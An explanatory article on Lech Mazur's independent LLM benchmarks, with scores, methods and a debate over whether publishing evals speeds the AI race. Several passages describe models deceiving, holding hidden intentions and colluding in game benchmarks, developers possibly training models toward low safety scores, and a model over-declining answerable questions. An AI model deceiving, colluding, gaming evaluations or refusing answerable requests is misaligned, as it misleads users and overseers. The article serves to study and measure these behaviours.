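# Lech Mazur's language model benchmarks and his views on AI progress

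## Lech Mazur and the benchmarks he publishes

Lech Mazur runs a web publishing company in Illinois. Since 2024 he has also written and maintained a series of public benchmarks for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. The companies that make the models publish their own benchmark scores with each release, but Mazur works outside those companies. His tasks are varied and include newspaper word puzzles, questions that have no answer, very short stories, and games in which models bargain and bluff. He posts the results under his own name on X and on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI, and as zone411 on Hacker News, a forum for programmers.

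### From websites to language models

Mazur founded Advameg in 2000 and is still its president and chief executive. The company says it has over 50 websites and more than 20 million unique visitors a month, though one of the rankings it quotes beside those numbers dates from 2016. Its largest site, City-Data.com, collects data on places in the United States and has a forum with over 2 million registered users. Most of the others are reference works, such as an encyclopedia of surgery and a patent archive. Two sites on the company's list in August 2026 concern mathematics. ProofAtlas is a workspace where AI agents try different routes to a proof, criticize one another's attempts and turn the successful ones into results that the proof-checking language Lean can verify. PhysAtlas maps the mathematics used in physics.

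Mazur worked on machine learning before he started his benchmarks. On his LessWrong profile, he lists a model that predicted COVID-19 cases by county and an AI assistant for composing melodies. He later explained that he limited the assistant to catchy tunes because singing software was already quite good and because this approach gives professional musicians more flexibility than a system that does everything at once.

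In 2024 Mazur built an ensemble, a system that combines several models and passes a question through several steps of reasoning. It beat the best single models he compared it with. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 78.2 against 75.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 56.0 against 52.5 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On word puzzles it scored 34.9 against GPT-4o's 26.5. It was slower and more expensive to run than the single models. He said he might release it if enough people were interested.

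The ensemble lost its lead on the puzzles in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-preview scored 87.1, compared with 37.8 for Mazur's best ensemble. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Mazur had instead been adding steps from outside the models.

### How the tests began and how to read them

Mazur published his first benchmark in 2024 as a forum comment. He had run language models on 267 puzzles from Connections, the *New York Times* game in which a player sorts sixteen words into four hidden groups. He gave every puzzle with three prompts, in upper and lower case. Of the eleven models, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, with 31.0 points out of 100, and four scored below 5. He then edited the comment to add bigger models, and he has worked in much the same way since.

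Each benchmark now has its own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with a description and a leaderboard. When a new model comes out, Mazur tests it and adds it to the leaderboard if he has access. In early 2025 he added Claude 3.7 Sonnet to three leaderboards, but he could not yet add Grok 3 because its maker did not let other people's programs use it. His rankings can therefore be out of date within weeks.

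In early 2025 Mazur wrote that he had no funding and built the tests mostly out of curiosity, not to advance capabilities or safety or to publish papers. He is therefore independent of sponsors but has to watch his costs. In an early 2026 comment, zone411 put off running Anthropic's Opus until a possible next edition because "Opus gets expensive", and added that it would then be fair to run GPT-5.4 at extra high as well.

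"Extra high" is a reasoning setting, which controls how much a model may reason during a test, from none upwards. The setting can matter more than the choice of model. On the current, extended version of the Connections test, zone411 gave GPT-5.4 a score of 94.0 at extra high, 92.0 at medium and 32.8 with no reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed little, scoring 57.6 when it could reason at length and 55.2 when it could not. GPT-5.4 therefore beats Sonnet 4.6 on this test at the upper settings but scores lower than it with reasoning off.

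Saturation and contamination make a benchmark less useful. Saturation is the point at which top scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates the best models. Gemini 3 Pro has scored 96.8 on the extended Connections test, so a better model can gain at most 3.2 points. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If a model trained on a web page containing the solution to a puzzle, it may recall the answer without working anything out, and its score then overstates its skill.

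Murphy (2026) argues in *Agent Island* that both faults make progress hard to track over time, and proposes games between models as a remedy. In a winner-take-all game, a new model can always outperform the current leader, so the test has no ceiling. Opponents also adapt, so models can't memorize a fixed list of answers. However, a model's rank depends on its opponents, so if every model improves equally, the rankings do not change. Most of the tests Mazur has added since January 2025 are games or arguments of this general type.

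Stories pose a different problem because they have no answer key. The usual solution is an LLM grader, a language model that scores other models' output, but graders have faults of their own. In one example from Mazur (2026), GPT-5.4 compared two lightly edited versions of a story about a midnight bakery, then compared them again in the opposite order. Both times it chose the version that came first.

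### The set

The table lists the benchmarks Mazur had released by May 2026. Except for Connections, each date is when zone411 announced the test on Hacker News; some GitHub pages went up earlier.

| Group | Benchmark | What a model has to do | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles and documents | Extended NYT Connections | Sort words into hidden groups | 2024 (first version) |
| | Confabulation | Decline misleading questions that a supplied text does not answer | October 2024 |
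| | Thematic Generalization | Infer a narrow theme from a few examples | January 2025 |
| | Round-Trip Translation | Carry a text into another language and back | Summer 2025 |
| Stories | Divergent Thinking | Come up with varied, unexpected material | December 2024 |
| | Creative Story-Writing | Write a short story | January 2025; third version summer 2025 |
| | Style and Range in Flash Fiction | Write very short stories, for a comparison of style and variety | Summer 2025 |
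| | Position Bias | Judge two versions of a story alike in either order | April 2026 |
| Games and arguments | Deceptiveness and Gullibility | Write convincing disinformation, and resist it | October 2024 |
| | Step Race | Talk in public, then pick a move in secret | January 2025 |
| | Elimination Game | Outlast the other players through alliances and deception | February 2025 |
| | Public Goods Game | Pay into a common pot and punish other players | March 2025 |
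| | Emergent Price-Fixing | Trade in an auction where agents may collude | Summer 2025 |
| | Bazaar | Make economic decisions under uncertainty | Summer 2025 |
| | Pact | Negotiate head to head | Summer 2025 |
| | Sycophancy | Give the same verdict on a dispute whichever side tells it | March 2026 |
| | Debate | Argue against another model | March 2026 |
| | Persuasion | Change another model's view over several turns | March 2026 |
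| | Buyout Game | Bargain, transfer money and take over rivals | March 2026 |

### Which scores would be bad to raise

People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether anyone should publish such tests. In early 2025 a LessWrong user called Quinn argued against it in *What's the deal with evals*. ("Evals", short for evaluations, covers benchmarks and other tests of AI systems.) Quinn wrote that companies try to do better on every new chart where they have not yet done well, so evals speed up the AI race. In Quinn's view, an eval is justified only if it helps defense more than it helps the race and the companies would not have built it themselves. Quinn was writing mainly about what philanthropists fund. Mazur takes no such money, but the point about charts applies equally to him.

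Mazur replied that the complaint blurs a distinction between evals, which he drew using the eight tests he had at the time. For each test, he asked how safety would change if developers improved their models until they scored well on it.

He put Step Race and the half of the deception benchmark that rewards convincing disinformation at the harmful end. To do better at Step Race, he wrote, models "must learn to deceive others and hold hidden intentions". He called Connections and Thematic Generalization likely somewhat negative because a higher score means a more capable model. That is a reason for concern only if more capable models are, other things equal, less safe, which many people on LessWrong accept and many AI developers would not. He thought the two writing tests were probably not dangerous. He expected three tests to do some good: the Public Goods Game, which could teach models "not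 to overvalue selfishness", the half of the deception benchmark that measures resistance to disinformation, and the confabulation test, where a better score means fewer invented answers.

This answers Quinn only in part. It shows that the direction of the push differs from test to test, but by Mazur's own count four of the eight push, at least in part, the wrong way. It also assumes that developers train on the tests, which they need not do. A developer can run Step Race without ever training on it, and a high score is then a warning about the model. L Rudolf L, one of the creators of SAD, defended that test along these lines. SAD measures situational awareness, roughly how much a model understands about what it is and its circumstances, and L Rudolf L thought it unclear who would try to maximize such a score. On this view, without good evals "we are flying blind" about what models can do.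 For a dangerous trait, then, the harm Mazur describes comes from training on the test, and using the score as a warning may well be worthwhile.

SAD's creators were more worried about the opposite misuse. A company might train its model towards a *low* score to make it look safer, and the training might lower the score more than it reduces the trait. Scores can also mislead at the benign end of Mazur's list. A model that declines every question never invents an answer, so it would top a ranking based only on confabulations despite being useless. When Mazur published the first confabulation chart, he warned that it "isn't very informative" without the non-response rate, which is how often a model declines to answer a question that the supplied text does answer.

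Step Race also may not have to reward lying. Mazur's *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark* describes a game in which players talk openly, then each secretly picks 1, 3 or 5 steps, and any who pick the same number don't move. Three players could avoid collisions by honestly dividing up the numbers, but whoever took the 5 every time would pull ahead, so players have a reason to promise one number and play another. Mazur's label therefore seems fair as a guess about what training would produce, though finding out how much the winners lie requires looking at the games themselves.

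In at least one later case, Mazur wanted companies to try to improve their scores on his benchmark. He told a reader on X that he built the Position Bias test because GPT-5.4 had annoyed him with this fault in everyday use, and that he hoped to "shame the labs into eliminating this failure mode". This puts Quinn's mechanism to good use, since the chart that companies cannot resist improving measures something that ought to improve.

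It is hard to say how strong the mechanism is for a hobbyist's leaderboard. On Hacker News, zone411's announcements of his own benchmarks drew between 1 and 17 points each, while his link to the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a short public warning about the risk of extinction from AI, drew 341. Forum points are a poor guide to what engineers at AI companies look at, but they give no reason to think that Step Race has made any model more deceitful.

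### The case for defensive AI

In the same reply, Mazur suggested deliberately designing evals to help create defensive AIs, rather than just sorting existing tests after the fact. By defensive AIs he meant systems that protect people against threats from other AIs, or from AIs and humans acting together. He argued that developing a protective AI "might be the best we can hope for" because capabilities were growing rapidly, companies and nations were racing one another, and governments showed little concern for an international treaty, citing the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as evidence of the last point.

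This argument rests on the lack of a better option, so it is only as strong as his pessimism about treaties. Someone who thought an agreement was within reach would work on that first, since a defensive AI is also a powerful system that has to be built and controlled. The proposal is also dual-use, because a model that can spot another model's lies probably has much of the skill needed to lie, and Mazur's deception benchmark measures both skills on the same kind of material. Quinn had already granted that everything worth doing is "at least a little dual use", so this does not defeat the proposal, but it does make the harmful and useful halves of that benchmark harder to separate than the sorting suggests.

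Mazur added that it might be better to keep such tests private and independent. Privacy would deal with contamination and give companies no new leaderboard to compete on. But if the tests are meant to help create defensive AIs, whoever trains those AIs needs some access to the tests, or at least to the results. Mazur did not say who should hold the tests or who should build the systems. A private test might work best as a final check on a model that its developers had trained by other means. None of the benchmarks he had announced on Hacker News by May 2026 is labeled as a test for defensive AI, though that is also what one would expect if he had kept such tests private.

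## Connections puzzles and his views on AI progress

Connections is the oldest of Mazur's benchmarks, with scores from early 2024 through 2026. Over that period the best models went from missing most of the groups to finding nearly all of them, and Mazur made the test harder partway through. He draws on these scores when commenting on the pace of AI progress.

### The puzzle and the scoring rules

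The sixteen words of a Connections puzzle come without any themes, so the player has to work out both the themes and the four groups. Here is an invented example:

BASS, CARD, CUP, DASH, FLOUNDER, HEEL, KEY, LACE, LURCH, PERCH, REEL, SKATE, SOLE, STUMBLE, TONGUE, TOTTER

The groups are parts of a shoe (heel, lace, sole, tongue), fish (bass, flounder, perch, skate), words that go before "board" (card, cup, dash, key) and ways of moving unsteadily (lurch, reel, stumble, totter). Three of the words fit two groups. Sole is also a fish, skate also goes before "board", and flounder also means to move clumsily. A player who puts sole with the fish will find only three parts of a shoe and have to start again.

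On the *New York Times* site, players submit one group at a time, get a hint when they are one word away, and can make several mistakes before they lose. Mazur gives a model one attempt and no hints. Each correct group earns 0.25 points, and the final score is a percentage of the points available. In *nyt-connections* on GitHub, Mazur describes the three prompts as not optimized for language models. Using several prompts, in upper and lower case, makes a model's score less likely to depend on the wording of one prompt.

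### Scores on the original version

In early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Claude 3 Opus 27.3 on Mazur's set of 267 puzzles. After he expanded the set to 436, they scored 28.3 and 24.8. He has said that the first puzzles were easier, which would explain the drop. Because he tested later models on the larger set, GPT-4 Turbo's 28.3 is the better starting point for comparison.

Academic researchers also found models weak at Connections. A team led by Julian Togelius at New York University found that GPT-4 solved about 29 percent of puzzles, according to NYU's *Can you solve Connections better than a computer?*. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully solved only 18 percent, and even novice human players did better. Mazur's score of 25.9 for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is consistent with that result because he awards partial credit. A model that found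 exactly one group in every puzzle would score 25 on his benchmark without fully solving any.

*Connecting the Dots* also sorted the puzzles by the knowledge they require. Models were decent at grouping words by meaning but had more trouble with encyclopedic facts, multiword expressions, and groups that depend on both the form of a word and its meaning.

The NYU team raised GPT-4's score to 39 percent by prompting it to go through the puzzle step by step. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1 did far better, scoring 87.1 in September 2024 and 90.7 in January 2025 on Mazur's 436 puzzles. Other reasoning models scored lower. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 scored 54.4 and OpenAI's small o1-mini scored 42.2.

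### Why the trick words make it harder

Mazur released Extended Connections on February 4, 2025, when o1 was scoring above 90 and its successor, o3, was on the way. Each puzzle includes up to four added trick words, and he checks that none fits any of the puzzle's categories.

Suppose the trick words in the example are hook, sock, sprint and violin. In the original puzzle, a player who has found the shoe parts, the fish and the "board" words has four words left, and they must be the last group. The player never has to notice what lurch, reel, stumble and totter have in common. In the extended puzzle, eight words are left, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Some wrong choices are tempting, because hook and reel both suggest fishing, and hook and sock are both punches.

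Adding four words that belong to no group also increases the number of possible wrong answers. Sixteen words can be divided into four groups of four in about 2.6 million ways. With twenty words, four of them left out, there are about 12.7 billion ways, though nobody solves these puzzles by trying them all.

The change also affects partial credit. On the original version, a model that found three groups could get full marks by putting the remaining words in the fourth. On the extended version, it gets 0.75 unless it also finds the fourth.

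o1 scored 70.8 on the new version, and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 18.7, against 27.9 on the old one. Some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves, since the set had grown to 651 by April 2025. According to lechmazur, the rankings changed little. Scores on the two versions are on different scales, however, and all the scores from here on are for the extended version unless the text says otherwise.

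### How much room is left

o1-pro, a slower and more expensive version of o1, reached 82.5 in March 2025. By the end of the year Gemini 3 Pro had scored 96.8. A cheaper Google model, apparently Gemini 3 Flash, scored 92.0, where Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 25.2. The next GPT models came close as well. zone411 gave GPT-5.2 a score of 88.6 at extra high reasoning and GPT-5.4 a score of 94.0. That comment has no date, but The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards, lists a GPT-5.4 model stamped March 5, 2026, so it is probably from that month or later.

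The extended version is therefore close to saturated at the top. Gemini 3 Pro achieved its score less than a year after the harder test launched. In his comments, Mazur gives no scores for the models that led the field in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but even a perfect score from one of them would add little information.

The test still separates other models. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored more than 30 points below GPT-5.4, although both were recent models from leading companies. The test also separates models running with little or no reasoning, where even GPT-5.4 is far from a perfect score.

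### What "no reasoning" means

The table compares models that Mazur tested both with and without reasoning. The Claude models could reason for up to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The GPT models ran at the "extra high" reasoning setting.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.2 | 33.6 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 1.9 |
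| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.2 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1 | 88.6 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.8 | 94.0 | 61.2 |

Reasoning raises the GPT models' scores by about 60 points and the newer Claude models' scores by about 2. This may be because Sonnet 4.6 identifies more of the groups right away than GPT-5.4 does, and then uses the extra reasoning time poorly.

But "off" may also mean different things at the two companies. Turning reasoning off removes the separate stretch of working before the reply, but a model may still work through the puzzle in the reply itself. If Claude tries out groups there before settling on an answer, while GPT-5.4 goes straight to its four groups, then Claude has done some reasoning and GPT-5.4 almost none. Counting the tokens in each model's replies would help settle this, but Mazur's comments don't include a count.

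The older Claude model's results are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 14.4 points higher with reasoning on than off. With reasoning off, Sonnet 4.5 scored more than twice as high as 3.7 had, and turning reasoning on added almost nothing, so the way the model answers, or what it can do without separate reasoning, had changed. Comparing models from one company at the same setting is safer than comparing Claude with GPT.

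Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the score rose by 5.4 points at extra high reasoning but by 20.6 at medium, from 71.4 to 92.0. GPT-5.4 at medium beats GPT-5.2 at extra high. OpenAI had made the model better at solving these puzzles with less reasoning, and a leaderboard with only the top setting would have shown little of that improvement.

### Comparison with human players

In March 2025, Mazur ran a separate comparison that was closer to how people play than a single attempt without feedback. He had nine models submit one group at a time, told them whether each guess was correct, one word away or wrong, and stopped them after four mistakes. He compared their results with *New York Times* figures on human players for December 2024 to February 2025, which a Reddit user had compiled.

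The average player solved about 71 percent of the puzzles, with daily rates ranging from 39 percent on the hardest day to 98 percent on the easiest. Of the nine models, DeepSeek R1 came closest to the average player, and o1 won 98.9 percent of its games. These win rates come from more forgiving rules, so they aren't comparable to o1's scores of 90.7 on the original test and 70.8 on the extended one.

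lechmazur warned that people who play Connections choose to do so and are probably better at it than the general population. If so, the models' lead over people in general was larger than the comparison suggests.

He also noted that elite players had won every game in the period, which put o1 just below them. The gap may be a single game, since the three months had 90 daily puzzles and 98.9 percent of 90 is 89. A player with a true win rate of 98.9 percent would get through 90 games without a loss about 37 percent of the time. Many people play, so some will have perfect records partly through luck, and the figures can't establish that the best humans were better than o1. Mazur suggested counting the mistakes each side makes before solving a puzzle, which would separate players who nearly always win.

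### Whether the models remember the answers

Solutions to the daily puzzles soon appear online, so contamination is a risk. To test for it, Mazur scored the models separately on the newest 100 puzzles. A model that relied on memorized solutions should do worse on those.

In April 2025 the leading models did almost as well on the new puzzles as on the full set. o1-pro scored 81.5 against 82.5 overall, and o1 scored 70.2 against 70.8. Some other models had larger gaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.8 against 54.1, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 12.0 against 18.7. Llama 3.1 405B, also from 2024, did better on the new puzzles, scoring 18.8 against 16.2.

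A lower score on recent puzzles is hard to interpret. As lechmazur pointed out, the earliest puzzles were easier, so a model that had memorized no solutions could still do worse on recent ones. Chance also affects scores, and the standard error on 100 puzzles can be as high as five points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop is within that range. GPT-4o's drop is more difficult to attribute to chance, because the standard error is only about three points for scores as low as 12, but harder puzzles could still explain it.

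The steady scores are more informative, because if the newer puzzles are harder and o1 does about as well on them, its score probably doesn't come from memory of the old solutions. The check is weaker for models released in spring 2025, because some of the "new" puzzles had been online for months by then and could have been in their training data.

This check predates GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.4's scores with and without reasoning provide some indirect evidence against memorization. A model that had memorized the solutions could give many of them immediately, yet GPT-5.4 scores only 32.8 without reasoning. Pure recall is therefore an unlikely explanation for its score of 94.0, though contamination is still possible because long reasoning might help a model retrieve something it half remembers. The same argument doesn't make recall less likely for Sonnet 4.6, whose score hardly depends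 on reasoning.

### Would progress have slowed without reasoning models?

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that did not reason before answering. Mazur found it better than GPT-4o on four of his benchmarks: Connections, confabulation, creative writing and thematic generalization. It scored 34.2 on Extended Connections, compared with 22.7 for that month's version of GPT-4o. But he was not very impressed, given the model's size and cost. He thought people would by then have been discussing a slowdown in AI if not for reasoning models.

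His own scores up to then support him. On the original Connections test, no single model without reasoning beat GPT-4 Turbo's 28.3 in the year or so before he moved to the extended version, while reasoning models passed 90. GPT-4.5 then improved on GPT-4o, but scored less than half as high as o1 on the extended test.

Later results from OpenAI show the same pattern. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored 32.8 in 2026, slightly below GPT-4.5's score a year earlier. The puzzle set may have changed, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful, but the scores show no large gain. Almost all of the progress from 34.2 to 94.0 appears only with reasoning on.

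There are two problems with treating this as proof. First, OpenAI built GPT-5.4 to reason, so its score with reasoning off doesn't show what the company would have achieved by spending the same year and money on models that answer directly. Second, Claude's score without reasoning rose from 19.2 to 55.2. We can't tell from the scores whether this is the kind of progress Mazur thought was running out or whether it still came from reasoning, since the newer Claudes may work through the puzzle in their replies or may have learned to answer directly from training on reasoning.

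Mazur made a related argument in a LessWrong discussion about whether 2024 had brought a significant advance, given that GPT-5 had not come out. He answered that o1-pro had brought one in December 2024, with a "huge" lead over GPT-4 Turbo in science questions, mathematics and competitive programming. He also called ordinary o1 "a massive advancement". He did not think it mattered what OpenAI called the model.

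Skeptics of reasoning models responded to this kind of evidence by asking how far the gains would spread. A computer can check answers in mathematics, programming contests and Connections, which makes it easier to train a model on them. A model might improve greatly on these tasks but hardly improve on work where nobody can say exactly what a right answer is. Mazur's examples don't answer this objection, because they all come from tasks with checkable answers.

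Broader measures do show that progress continued. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one index. GPT-5 scores 150.0, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 155.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) 156.3. Their error ranges overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain. All three are reasoning models, tested at high settings. Their scores fit Mazur's view that reasoning kept progress going, but they don't show what would have happened without it.

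### What he has said about timelines

None of these comments includes a year for human-level AI or a probability of catastrophe. In early 2026 zone411 wrote that rationalists, the community around LessWrong, had been "right about everything that mattered", and named AI as one of three examples. Many rationalists expect powerful AI soon and consider it dangerous, but their predicted dates vary widely, so the remark doesn't imply a particular forecast.

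Mazur wrote on LessWrong that he had been looking for stocks to bet against, among companies likely to suffer from competitors built around AI. This was harder than he expected because nearly every candidate was promoting its own AI products. He doubted that many of them would adapt easily, but he thought they were clearly committed to trying. In another comment he cited surveys showing rapid AI adoption, including one by the consultancy Bain in which the average number of AI uses in production doubled between October 2023 and December 2024.

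In February 2025, Mazur expected that year's new reasoning models to reach the maximum score on the original Connections test, and he made the extended version to be ready for them. He was roughly right and, if anything, too cautious, since by the end of 2025 the best model was close to the maximum score on the extended version as well.

The other expectation concerns open models, which anyone can download and run. Mazur welcomed Anthropic's steps against misuse but pointed out that the company controls only its own models, and he guessed that open coding agents and models were "maybe a year behind". On June 20, 2026, The Aggregate Digest reported a score of 92.7 for GLM-5.2, from a Chinese family of open models, on the "NYT Connections Older Models" leaderboard. The newsletter doesn't name Mazur, but the leaderboard is probably based on his test. If it is, GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4's medium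 score about three months after that model came out, though it still trailed Gemini 3 Pro's score from late 2025. That suggests a gap of less than a year on word puzzles, though at this level the test leaves the leading models little room to pull ahead. Mazur was talking mainly about coding agents, for which the gap could be quite different.

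## Tests that language models help to build or grade

Human editors write both the puzzles and the answers for Connections. Language models help build or grade three of Mazur's other benchmarks. Models suggested the questions for his confabulation test, but a person checked them. For thematic generalization, models both wrote and checked the questions. The creative writing benchmark has no right answers to check, so models judge the stories.

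### Questions with no answer in the text

Confabulations, or invented answers, are a particular problem in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program looks up documents and passes them to a model to answer from. Users need to know when the documents don't contain the answer.

Mazur gives each model recent articles and asks misleading questions about them. Many of the questions that models suggested could in fact be answered, so he kept only the 201 that a person had confirmed were unanswerable. To save work, he had people check only questions for which at least one model had already made up an answer, so the results don't show how often models confabulate in ordinary use. This selection may also be unfair to older models, because a model whose mistake put a question into the set will probably repeat that mistake when tested.

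The non-response rate comes from a separate set of 2,612 hard questions that the articles do answer. Mazur ranks models by the average of the two rates, and lower is better. A model that declined everything would average 50, which is worse than any of the 66 models on his leaderboard of August 7, 2025, some of which appear here:

| Model | Confabulation rate (%) | Non-response rate (%) | Average | Rank |
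|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 10.9 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May preview) | 5.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning on) | 2.5 | 23.9 | 13.2 | 13 |
| o3 (high reasoning) | 24.8 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 20 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 38.1 | 3.5 | 20.8 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.3 | 14.2 | 40.3 | 66 |

GPT-5 came first, but it confabulated more than four times as often as Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 ranked lower because it declined to answer nearly a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Which model is better depends on how much worse a confabulation is than a non-response. If confabulations counted three times as much as non-responses, Sonnet 4 would rise to second and GPT-5 would fall to twelfth. The order at the top is also uncertain because 201 questions is a fairly small set. The top five averages are within a point of one another, and the standard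 error of GPT-5's average is about one point.

Mazur thought reasoning appeared to help. DeepSeek R1 had lower confabulation and non-response rates than DeepSeek V3-0324, which does not reason before answering. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning cut confabulations from 25.2 to 7.9 percent but raised non-responses from 14.3 to 21.5 percent, so part of the improvement came from greater caution.

The test doesn't measure accuracy on the answerable questions. A wrong answer to one of them still counts as a response, so it doesn't raise the model's non-response rate.

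Mazur has criticized a different way of measuring hallucinations, the broader term for a model's unsupported statements. He wrote that a popular GitHub leaderboard used a model to check summaries of documents, and that he had found this led to a very high error rate and different rankings. He didn't name the leaderboard, but his description fits Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which uses a detection model called HHEM-2.1 to find unsupported claims in summaries.

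Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, agrees with part of this criticism. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* says that the limitations of existing detection methods led its researchers to build a new grader, FaithJudge. The best detectors have been right only about half the time on difficult summaries, although they presumably do better on ordinary ones. FaithJudge is also a language model, but it works from examples of hallucinations that people have marked. Vectara has since replaced its original documents with a larger and harder set.

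Vectara accepts that automatic checking was a weakness but has tried to improve the checker, while Mazur chose a task that needs less checking. Once a person has confirmed that a text doesn't answer a question, any answer a model gives is a confabulation, whereas a grader of summaries has to compare every claim with the source. The different rankings don't prove that Vectara's were wrong, because a model could summarize faithfully and still make up an answer to a misleading question. Mazur gave no figure for the error rate he found.

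### Guessing a hidden theme

In the thematic generalization test, a model must work out a narrow theme from a few examples. Mazur reports in *LLM Thematic Generalization Benchmark* that five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 2,000 themes. For each theme, models supplied four examples that fit and twenty near misses, which belong to a broader or overlapping category.

Models that were given the theme then scored all 24 items. Mazur threw out a set if one of its real examples scored unusually badly or its best near misses weren't convincing, which left 810 sets. The model being tested isn't given the theme. It gets three of the real examples and three near misses, then scores eight candidates from 0 to 10. One candidate is the fourth real example, and the other seven are misleading.

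In one set, the examples are a clay pot, a bamboo sieve and a calabash gourd spoon. The near misses are a plastic serving spoon, a rubber spatula and a plastic strainer. The candidates are:

- cast iron skillet
- wooden mortar
- nylon cooking utensils
- ceramic bowl
- stone grinding wheel
- porcelain plate
- silicone baking mat
- bamboo steamer basket

The near misses suggest that the theme excludes synthetic materials, which rules out the nylon utensils and the silicone mat. The calabash spoon suggests West Africa, which makes the bamboo steamer, a tool associated with Chinese cooking, less likely. The intended answer is the wooden mortar. The hidden theme is traditional West African tools for preparing food, each made mainly from a single natural material.

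But "kitchen tools made from natural materials" also fits all six clues, and under that theme the steamer or the grinding wheel would be a good answer. The checking models couldn't detect this problem because they were given the theme. They could confirm that a mortar fits it, but not that three examples are enough to identify it. Mazur argues that leading models can reliably check a test they would struggle to take, because it is easy for them to tell whether an item fits a known theme and much harder to infer a hidden one. That is a good argument that the items are correctly labeled, but it doesn't establish that every puzzle has only one reasonable answer.

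The final score is the average rank that a model gives the real example. As of March 14, 2025, the last update Mazur lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was first of 33 models at 1.73, and Gemma 2 27B was last at 2.60. Random scoring would average 4.5, the midpoint of 1 to 8, so even Gemma had picked up much of the pattern.

The leading models have similar scores. o1 and DeepSeek R1 both averaged 1.80, and GPT-4.5 averaged 1.93, compared with 1.96 for a much older version of GPT-4o. Because some themes are ambiguous, the best achievable average is probably above 1, but we don't know by how much. Results for people would help show how many of the remaining errors come from the models rather than the ambiguous themes, but Mazur lists none.

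Mazur checked whether models did better on themes they had written themselves and found that they did not. But if models all tend to produce the same kinds of category, one model's themes may still be easier for another model to guess than for a person.

### Ten elements and seven graders

For the creative writing benchmark, models write very short stories from a list of ten required elements: a character, an object, a concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. A list might include a retired ferry pilot, a jar of buttons and a wry tone. Every model gets the same lists, so none has an easier assignment. The requirements also make it harder for a model to reuse a stock story.

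Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original version of the test. Each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words, and seven LLM graders scored every story on 16 questions. Six questions covered craft, such as plot and originality, and ten covered how well the story used each required element. The result was an average score from 0 to 10.

Mazur later expanded the rubric to 18 questions, which leaves eight for craft, and replaced the ordinary average with a power mean. To calculate it, he takes the square root of each score, finds the weighted average of the roots, and squares the result:

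score = (w₁√x₁ + w₂√x₂ + … + w₁₈√x₁₈)²

Here each x is the score on one question, each w is that question's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a story scores 9 and 4 on two equally weighted questions. The square roots are 3 and 2, their average is 2.5, and 2.5 squared is 6.25. An ordinary average would be 6.5. A story that scored 6.5 on both questions would still get 6.5, so the power mean favors a consistent story over one that is excellent in one respect and weak in another.

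The penalty equals the variance of the scores' square roots, so it is larger when the scores are further apart. It is 0.25 in this example, but only about 0.03 for scores of 9 and 7. If graders give most stories between 7 and 9 on every question, the power mean will hardly change the ranking. It mainly matters when a story fails badly at something, for example by leaving out a required element.

### Whether the grades can be trusted

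Mazur removed the graders one at a time to test whether any single grader was deciding the results, and the top group barely changed. This makes it less likely that the top results depend on one grader with odd preferences, or one that favors stories by its own company's models. The test is little help in detecting preferences that all seven graders share. If they all rate ornate prose higher than human readers would, removing one still leaves six that do.

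He also found a correlation of 0.836 between the craft scores and the element scores, so one set accounts for about 70 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation could reflect real quality, since a model that plots well may also be good at working an element such as a jar of buttons into the story. It could also be a halo effect, where a grader's overall impression of a story influences every answer. In that case, the 18 questions provide much less information than their number suggests.

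An experiment could help separate the two explanations, which the correlation alone can't do. Someone could take a well-written story, remove one required element without making the prose worse, and grade it again. If the score for that element fell sharply and the craft scores stayed the same, the graders would be answering the questions separately.

Neither of Mazur's checks compares the graders with human readers. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for other stories, using 2,480 pairs from Reddit with known human preferences. The best general-purpose model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with people 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models trained specifically on story preferences reached 78 percent.

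A judge that is right 73 percent of the time may still rank models correctly, because a benchmark averages over hundreds of stories. If readers prefer model A's story to model B's 60 percent of the time, and the judge's mistakes are random, the judge would choose A about 55 percent of the time. That understates A's lead, but with enough stories, A would still rank above B.

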